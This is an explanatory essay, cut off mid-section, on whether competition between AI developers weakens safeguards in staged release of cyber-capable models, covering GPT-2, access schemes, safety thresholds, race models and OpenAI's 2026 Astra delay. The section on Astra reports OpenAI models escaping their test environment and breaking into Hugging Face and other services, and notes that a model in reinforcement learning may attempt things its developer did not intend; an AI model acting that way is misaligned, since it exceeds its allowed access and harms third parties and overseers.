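# Competitive pressure and the weakening of safeguards in the staged release of dual-use AI

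## Dual-use AI capabilities and the stages of release

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that is useful for both protection and attack. In 2026, the one that most concerned AI developers was the ability to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use staged release for models with this ability, giving access first to a few vetted organisations and then to more users, with conditions at each stage. Meanwhile, the developer may lose customers, revenue, staff or influence to a rival that releases sooner, admits more users or sets fewer limits. Competitive pressure is the expectation of that loss, and the question is whether it weakens the safeguards around dangerous capabilities.

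### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that became public in April 2026, illustrates why the defensive and offensive uses are so hard to separate. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs a large share of the world's servers. In 2017, a change meant to speed up one of the kernel's encryption modules introduced a logic error. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the error lets an ordinary user write data into the page cache, the copy of files that the kernel holds in memory. An attacker can use this to alter a trusted program in memory and take control of the whole machine. The file on disk is unchanged, so an investigator who examines only the disk may find nothing.

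A flaw in Linux called Copy Fail went unnoticed for nine years. Theori (2026), the security company that discovered it, reported that its AI code-analysis tool needed about an hour to find it. Copy Fail was then a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. The exploit, the code or procedure that turns a flaw into a working attack, was 732 bytes long, and Theori reported that it succeeded every time on every major version of Linux since 2017.

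The Linux security team received the report on 23 March 2026, and a fix entered the main kernel code on 1 April. The public learned of the flaw on 29 April. Within a day a working exploit was on the code-sharing site GitHub, and UCLA noted that real attacks had been reported by 30 April. On 1 May, the United States' cybersecurity agency added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). A fix in the main code protects users only after the distributions (the organisations that package Linux for users) ship it and administrators install it. Tom's Hardware reported, from a discussion on a security mailing list, that the distributions had received no advance notice and that some had no fix ready when the exploit came out.

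Throughout those weeks, defenders trying to fix the flaw and attackers trying to break in both needed to know where the error was, which inputs triggered it and what an intruder could gain. Even the exploit helps a maintainer, since it proves that the flaw is real and can be used to test the fix.

A model that is good at patching software vulnerabilities is also good at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Its security skills came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from specific training, and those gains improved both its patching and its exploiting. A developer therefore cannot easily build a model with only the defensive skills, and has to put limits around the finished model.

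Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, offer some precedent for optimism. They also caused worry when people first ran them at large scale, and attackers did use them, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way eventually, though they allow that attackers may have the advantage at first if developers release carelessly. This possibility explains the interest in giving defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability before attackers get an equivalent one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this a "defender's window". Its value depends on what defenders do with it, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that patches are usually installed weeks to months after their release.

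### Timing, breadth and controls

A developer with such a model decides when to release it, to whom, and under what controls.

Timing matters mainly in relation to safeguards, and a release is premature if it comes before the developer has the safeguards that its own stated standard requires. Breadth refers to who can use the model, which may be only the developer's own staff, vetted organisations in a restricted access programme, or, in a general release, any paying or registered user. A restricted access programme gives organisations a model, or a less guarded version of one, that the public cannot use. Controls are the safeguards, meaning all the measures that protect against misuse of a capability.

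A developer can make each of these choices separately. A restricted access programme often gives few users access but applies loose controls, because security firms have to write exploits that strangers should not get. A developer can also open a model to everyone and block most security work on it. Judging whether a company has become less careful requires looking at all three choices, since tightening one can offset loosening another.

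The main kinds of safeguard are these:

- trained refusals, where the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests;
- classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that watch requests and answers and block or reroute the dangerous ones;
- identity checks, which tie an account to a real person or organisation and can open up work that others may not do;
- monitoring of use, so that the developer can spot abuse and close the account;
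- security of the model, which keeps outsiders from stealing it and keeps the model inside its test environment. Examples in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) are encryption, isolated testing and restricted access to networks and tools.

All of these safeguards can fail. A jailbreak, for instance, is a way of prompting that gets past them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Developers respond by layering safeguards, so that if a request gets past one, another may still stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers for each stage of a model's life: sealed-off computing environments during research, tests of behaviour and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale once customers do.

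Most of these safeguards work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can run it without a classifier, identity check or monitoring, and can train it further until the refusals are gone. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can withdraw it after clear misuse, which the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* counts in favour of such releases. Nobody can recall the copies once a model's parameters have been published or leaked. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access in 2022 and meant to publish the parameters later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

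### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

Staged release in AI goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to write coherent paragraphs by training to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld it and published a version less than a tenth of the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use the full model for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

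In May 2019 OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" for releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to assess its effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the steps as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between steps, OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs of misuse, and four outside research groups studied the models, including a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute.

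By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a plan to publish a replica but dropped it after talking with researchers. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues on *OpenGPT-2* and published a model with the full 1.5 billion parameters before OpenAI's final release. The two students had no earlier experience in language modelling, and they estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that delaying release protects people only if replication is difficult, and their own work suggested it was easy.

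MIT Technology Review found that some researchers considered OpenAI's staged release a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The Brown replica illustrates marginal risk, a concept used heavily in later disputes, which is the risk a release adds given what is already available elsewhere. Because a comparable model was already free to download, the last stage of OpenAI's release added little risk.

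The staged release of GPT-2 also worked differently from those of 2026. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model and published the parameters of each, so it could stop after any step but could not undo one. In a restricted access programme, the developer keeps one model on servers it controls and gives access to more users over time, so it can restrict access again if needed.

### Matching access to the user

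OpenAI treated all possible users of GPT-2 alike, apart from its research partners. Differential access, a scheme proposed in 2025 for models with strong cyber abilities, is meant to shape access around the differences between users so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

"Promote access" is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages defenders to use them, for example through an accelerator that gives start-ups and established vendors early access and money to build protection for critical infrastructure. "Manage access" is the middle option, with identity checks, monitoring and different permissions for different users. A developer might authorise many vetted security researchers to generate exploits, under observation, so that they can improve open-source software.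 "Deny by default" restricts access to a select few and is for capabilities that would, for example, give a poorly resourced hacker the powers of a state. In the scheme's example, the operator, perhaps a government, keeps the model to itself and runs simulated attacks on other organisations at their request, so that these organisations learn their weaknesses without getting access to the model.

The developer chooses among these by rating the model's skill on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area determines the rating, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. The rating only roughly indicates risk, which also depends on how cheaply attackers can adopt the tool and how well their targets can respond.

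Even the strictest approach tries to give defenders some benefit. Strict denial is risky because attackers may steal or build a capable model and use it against defenders who have never worked with anything like it. But selective access makes the chosen organisations targets for thieves. Schools, hospitals and water utilities, which attackers already favour and which have little money or expertise, are also unlikely to be among the first to get access.

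### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Large developers write safety frameworks, which set out in advance what safeguards different capabilities require. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

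For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated in August 2026:

- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this for "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention".
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies no more than "a high level desired goal".

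Hardened systems are those whose owners have already put serious work into protecting them. A model meets the test if it can either produce the tools of an attack or plan and carry out a whole operation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at this level, in September 2026.

Thresholds like these make a developer's conduct easier to check, up to a point. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the level of assurance required for safeguards against misuse unclear. A vague standard makes a charge of premature release equally vague, and the word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the company's own judgement. The company can also change the standard. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI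 said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Erosion and recalibration

When a developer loosens a rule, competition is not necessarily the cause. Safeguard erosion means that a developer applies less testing, looser access limits or weaker blocking than it previously required for the same level of capability. Recalibration means that a developer relaxes a control because evidence showed it was unnecessary. The two can look identical from outside because they differ in what the developer knew when it made the change.

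The last stage of OpenAI's GPT-2 release is a fair example of recalibration. OpenAI had delayed the full model for fear that people would take machine-written text as genuine. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI reported that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had this evidence before the release, published the evidence, and could explain how it bore directly on the reason for the delay.

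Some evidence still suggested a risk of misuse, though. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had written in August that a usable detector would probably need 99.9% or better. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that their monitoring could miss states and sophisticated criminals. Recalibration is therefore compatible with some remaining risk, but it requires evidence about the risk itself. A competitor's release of something similar counts as such evidence only to the extent that it lowers the marginal risk.

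Safeguards can also weaken without a premature release. A developer that lowers its written standard and then meets the new one has broken no rule in force at the time of release. Identifying the change therefore requires comparing the new standard with what the developer previously required for a model of the same ability.

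## The argument that competition weakens safeguards

The usual argument that competition weakens safeguards does not depend on any developer being reckless. All of them may want strong safeguards and still end up with weak ones. It goes like this:

1. A developer gains by releasing a capability earlier than its rivals, or to more users.
2. Safeguards cost time, money or usefulness.
3. Much of the harm from misuse falls on people other than the developer and its customers.
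4. No developer can bind its rivals to wait or to keep their own safeguards.
5. Each developer therefore provides less safety than all of them would prefer.

### Testing the premises

Economists give several reasons why being early benefits a developer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users, and that customers who have built a model into their work find it costly to switch. A developer with a better model than its rivals can also use it to build the next one faster, but it can do this without releasing the model.

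Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, note that late entrants also have advantages, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market and the regulations. They cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. They therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case that applies if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The competition need not have an end point, since a developer may have to keep speeding up just to stay ahead.

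A careful developer spends more on testing, may release later, and may have to limit the product or give up a lucrative one. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this formally, with safe developers paying a cost and advancing more slowly than unsafe ones. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes instead that more safety training never makes a model less useful. That is reasonable for the failures Tsoy has in mind, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, but less so for dual-use capabilities, where a safeguard that blocks an intruder may also block a system's maintainer.

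One premise of the argument is that the harm falls on people other than the seller and buyer, which economists call an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The victim of a cyberattack may not be a customer of the company whose model the attacker used, and may never learn which model it was.

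There are four main objections to this premise:

- Liability. Courts could make developers pay for the harm. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a developer without competitors would have to pay for its interests to match society's. It is less than the full harm, because the developer also does not collect the full benefit. If users gain as much from a safe release as the developer earns, it should pay for half. But Askell and colleagues warn that a court may be unable to pin diffuse harms on one company, and that a large enough disaster would cost more than the company has.
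- Reputation. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), there is some chance that the public finds out about unsafe development, in which case nobody adopts the product. If carelessness earns 4 and care earns 3, a chance of exposure above 25% is enough to make care the better choice. This only works if someone does find out.
- Customers who buy safety. The Civitas Institute argues that competition can produce safer AI if customers know the risks, and that disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 help to inform them. Tsoy found that companies that build products on a model and compete with each other generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer of the underlying model, however, may invest too little because it cannot collect the full value of its investment. The think tank CNAS (2026) suggests that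 companies' commercial strategies could either raise or lower customers' demand for safety. In any case, customers mostly pay for their own safety, and a bank gains little from a classifier that stops strangers from attacking a hospital.
- Fear of regulation. A scandal could lead to strict rules. But these would burden the whole industry, so the careless developer would bear only part of the cost.

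Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces already make them pay for failures. Together, these incentives can be strong. Askell and colleagues think AI companies have the same kinds of incentives, but weaker ones.

The remaining premise is that developers cannot hold each other to an agreement. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

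A developer might still influence its rivals by example. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Gan found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that rivals only partly match one company's restraint, so it achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

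### A game with two developers

How much safety is lost depends on the payoffs, as a simple game illustrates. Two developers have the same dangerous capability, and each can release it now or wait until better safeguards are ready. If both wait, each gets 3. If one releases alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both release, they split the market and get 2 each. Whoever releases also pays c, the harm it expects to suffer itself through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

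| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − c |
| A releases | 4 − c, 0 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If the rival waits, releasing is better when 4 − c is more than 3, which means c is below 1. If the rival releases, releasing is better when 2 − c is more than 0, which means c is below 2. These thresholds give three cases.

When c is below 1, releasing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 0.5, both developers release and get 1.5 each, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. Promises to wait don't help, because each developer gains by breaking its promise. The payoffs have to change, for example through liability or a rule with penalties. With c at 0.5, a penalty of more than 1.5 for releasing early would make waiting the best choice whatever the rival does.

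When c is between 1 and 2, each developer wants to do what the other does, which makes this an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. There are two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both release, and which one occurs depends on whether the developers trust each other to wait. A developer should wait if it thinks the probability that its rival will wait is above 2 − c. That threshold is 80% when c is 1.2 and 20% when c is 1.8. Telling each other their plans and letting outsiders check them can be enough to get both developers to wait, without any penalties.

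When c is above 2, waiting is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does, so no agreement is needed. The danger is that a developer underestimates c. If it believes c is 0.5 when the true value is 2.5, it will release. The useful policies in this case are therefore better testing and better information about misuse.

Since c includes only the harm to the developer itself, a release could be disastrous for society and still have a c of 0.5. The incentive to release also depends on whether a developer can avoid the harm by waiting. If a release by either developer inflicts c on both, waiting while the rival releases yields 0 − c, which is always worse than the 2 − c from also releasing. A developer that expects its rival to release will therefore release too, however large c is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found in their model that companies may race even though they expect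 winning to be worse than nothing. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a part of the game:

- high trust, which is the probability that the rival waits;
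- shared upside, the 3 that each gets if both wait;
- low exposure, a smaller loss for a developer that waits alone;
- low advantage, a smaller gain for one that releases alone;
- shared downside, a worse result if both release.

Reducing exposure can remove the need for developers to trust each other. If a developer that waits alone gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because governments prefer to buy from it, then waiting is best for any c above 1. Askell and colleagues note that repeated interaction also helps, because a developer that cooperates now can earn trust and avoid retaliation later. They also stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

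### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of such a race. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it beats a more capable and more careful team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7, which scores 0.2. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, 50% in this example, and otherwise causes a disaster.

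A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are close in skill, and taking more risks can easily decide the race.

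Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, the importance of skill. Winning is worth s × e more than letting another team win, where e is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) is at least 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

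The same method works when each team knows its own capability, and a similar one when everyone knows everything. With µ at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
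| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, unless capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With e at 0.5 and µ at 4, for example, the risk falls from about 4.7% with two teams to about 4.0% with five.

In this model, information about capabilities increases the danger. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. This result doesn't show that developers should keep their progress secret, because the teams in the model choose only once and so can't use what they know to respond to a rival's restraint.

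### Later models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, where a disaster ends both companies' profits. The risk appears once capabilities get ahead of safety, which improves at a fixed rate. The results resemble the three cases of the game above. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are possible when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. In this model, secrecy makes things worse because the longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

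*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, adds uncertainty about whether a company's rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster. Transparency usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust a modest increase in it can backfire, because each company would rather the other stopped first.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed. Gan tries to quantify the effect of competition for the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, and a common rule would extend it to 69 months. In the main scenario, where developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of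 catastrophe, Gan attributes most of the difference in risk to competition for the market. If that chance is 25% instead, competition's share falls to 44%, averaged over two methods of calculation. These figures are illustrative. Gan assumed how fast the developers race and then set the strength of competition to match, so the model can't show that competition is what makes real companies go fast.

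*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some evidence from human participants. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more but could cause a setback at the end. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The researchers found the other patterns after these planned tests had failed, so the patterns need confirming, and company boards may behave differently from participants in a game.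 Still, the findings suggest paying attention to developers that have just been overtaken or whose rivals have just loosened a safeguard.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can also happen without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want only what is best for everyone, and who can each take some action alone. If each relies on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because one overly optimistic person is enough to make it happen. Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that each developer has an independent 10% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance of a release is then 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares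 this to the winner's curse, where the winner of an auction may well have paid too much.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone in such situations. The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without everyone's consent is usually beneficial. Both could be right about different cases. A researcher who publishes an unpopular finding, for example, is also acting unilaterally. The curse is weaker when developers share test results, because their errors are then less independent, though they may all make the same mistake.

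*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. This would be true even if no developer had anything to gain from being first. An early release by one developer therefore does not by itself show that competition was the cause.

### How access differs from building

Most of these models are about building AI, and decisions about access are different. A developer that postpones a release can keep training its next model, so it can be cautious about access without necessarily losing its technical lead. It can also decide separately when to release a model, how widely, and with what controls, whereas a team in *Racing to the Precipice* has a single level of safety.

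Waiting also carries some risk, because defenders go without the capability in the meantime. There is no single winner, since several developers can sell similar models, and the second release may add less risk than the first. This makes restraint harder to sustain. In the game above with c at 1.5, a developer needs to be 50% sure that its rival will wait before waiting itself. If c drops to 0.5 for each developer when both release, that threshold rises to 75%.

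Choi and colleagues come closest to modelling access, since their two companies already have the technology and only decide when to release it. Each can release immediately, or test first and release later if it finds no problem. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market. Suppose a model has a 52% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe release costs a company as much as a safe one earns, testing is perfect, and the two models' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both companies would make more money if both tested first. If releasing first secures 55% of the later market, both test. At 65%, both release immediately. At 60%, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and both may release immediately only out of what Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out.

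Competition can also cause too much delay. If testing is unreliable and the companies' AI models are similar, each company may hold back and let the other find out what goes wrong. So even a cautious decision may be a response to rivals. The theoretical model omits a middle option, a restricted access programme, which can bring in revenue, help defenders and produce information about misuse before a general release.

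### How to tell whether rivalry changed a release

Whether any of this happened in a particular case is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about competition in general: it doesn't always reduce safety, and its effects on access, timing and safety margins have to be established in each setting. The question is what the developer would have done if its rival had done nothing. The main alternatives are that it learned something new about the risks or that defenders needed the model, and these should leave different traces:

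| | Rivalry | New safety evidence | Demand from defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came just before | A rival's release, or a loss of customers | A finding about the risk behind the restriction | Requests from defenders without access |
| Who gets access | Customers the rival could win | Users the finding shows to be low-risk | Maintainers, hospitals, security teams |
| What happens to controls | They loosen without new evidence | Only the controls that the finding concerns loosen | They loosen for verified defenders only |

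Timing alone is weak evidence that a developer acted because of a rival, since nearly every release follows a rival's when developers release models every few weeks. The evidence is stronger if the developer had published a date or a condition for release and then dropped it after the rival's release, with no new test results in between. Internal messages from before the decision are better still. Public explanations are less reliable because a company would rather credit its safety research than its competitors. An admission that it acted because of a rival deserves more weight, since it is embarrassing.

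Comparisons can also help show why a developer lifted a restriction. If another developer had the same safety evidence but was under less pressure and kept its restrictions, the evidence probably wasn't the reason. The evidence probably wasn't the reason either if the developer kept the restriction for months despite requests from defenders, then lifted it days after a rival's release. Rivalry may be one of several causes, in which case the question is whether it changed the decision itself or only made it happen a few weeks sooner.

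The same questions apply to a decision to wait. A developer may hold a model back because of its risks, but also because it lacks the computing power to serve more users or wants to see how a rival's release goes.

By these standards, the last stage of GPT-2's release looks more like a response to evidence than to rivalry. Although the students' replica came first, OpenAI was already releasing larger versions in stages and had the new credibility ratings. The replica may have made the decision easier, but there is no sign that OpenAI would otherwise have withheld the model.

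## Release timing: premature release and delay

Judging whether a release was premature requires the developer's written standard as of the release date, a record of which safeguards were working by then, and a way to tell whether those safeguards met the standard.

A release can come too early for defenders without being premature in this sense. Suppose a developer's rules require a classifier that stops the model from writing exploits, and the classifier works on the day of release. Hospitals may still need six months to patch the flaws that the model can find. That is a good reason to wait or to adopt a stricter standard, but the developer has met its existing one. A release two days after a rival's may also be fully prepared, and a company without rivals can release prematurely through carelessness.

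A developer's rules usually specify what it must test and how good the results must be, but seldom how long testing must last. A compressed schedule makes testers more likely to miss something, but it doesn't by itself break a rule.

### Rushed tests and late documents in 2024 and 2025

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it launched that May, into about a week. According to the Post's sources, the company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that the tests were sufficient but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

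OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, in August, almost three months after the launch. In it, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its safety framework at the time allowed release. The release was rushed, but the published results don't show that it was premature. OpenAI had set the launch date before it had the results, which should worry outsiders. Because the results were good enough, nobody learned whether bad ones would have changed the date.

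In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023, and one of its testers said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

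Four days after that report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework for the first time since 2023, a change covered in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In the new version, OpenAI said it could now release better models more often and so needed tests that worked at that pace. It would rely on automated tests for each release and occasionally add slower, deeper studies.

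The shorter testing could be recalibration, since automated tests can measure a known skill in hours. That explanation is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought to test for, which is what the GPT-4 tester was describing. One way to settle this would be to run both the shorter and longer processes on the same model and see what only the longer one finds.

Some developers also released models before, or without, publishing safety documents. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

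Both replies depend on how the company classified its own product. In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. If an experimental model that anyone can use counts as a significant release, Google was late under that commitment. But the missing report is a matter of disclosure. The safeguards may have been in place all along, though outsiders had no way to check.

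The stakes were also lower then. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in cybersecurity or biology, a claim it could no longer make in the summer of 2026. By severe harm it meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and several other services. The incident delayed Astra, the company's next major model, although Astra was not involved.

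OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well, and a model with strong hacking skills may attempt things its developer did not intend. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. Work on customer products continued.

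On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It said it would pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

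OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause was over, but the largest reinforcement learning run and many tasks involving Astra or other cyber models were still on hold. Each had to move to a more secure environment before it could resume, and safety research went first.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model to the public with most of its advanced security work blocked. Selected testers got fuller access, and the Daybreak programme for defenders was to follow.

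The evidence for the Critical finding came mainly from OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they gave the model a browser's source code and a goal, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the official version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

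Irregular, an outside testing company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, though it could have used this result to argue that Astra fell just short of the threshold.

It's hard to know how much time OpenAI lost. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson said the release was late by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly because of extra safety work. OpenAI had not published a planned release date to compare this with. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it until 28 August delayed those versions more than the model released on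 3 September.

Even so, the costs were probably substantial. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million, and the new monitoring requires additional computing. OpenAI also regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, and it was withholding the features those customers would most want.

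### What the framework required

Whether the release was premature depends on what OpenAI had promised to do when a model reached Critical. The version of the framework from April 2025 contains four relevant statements:

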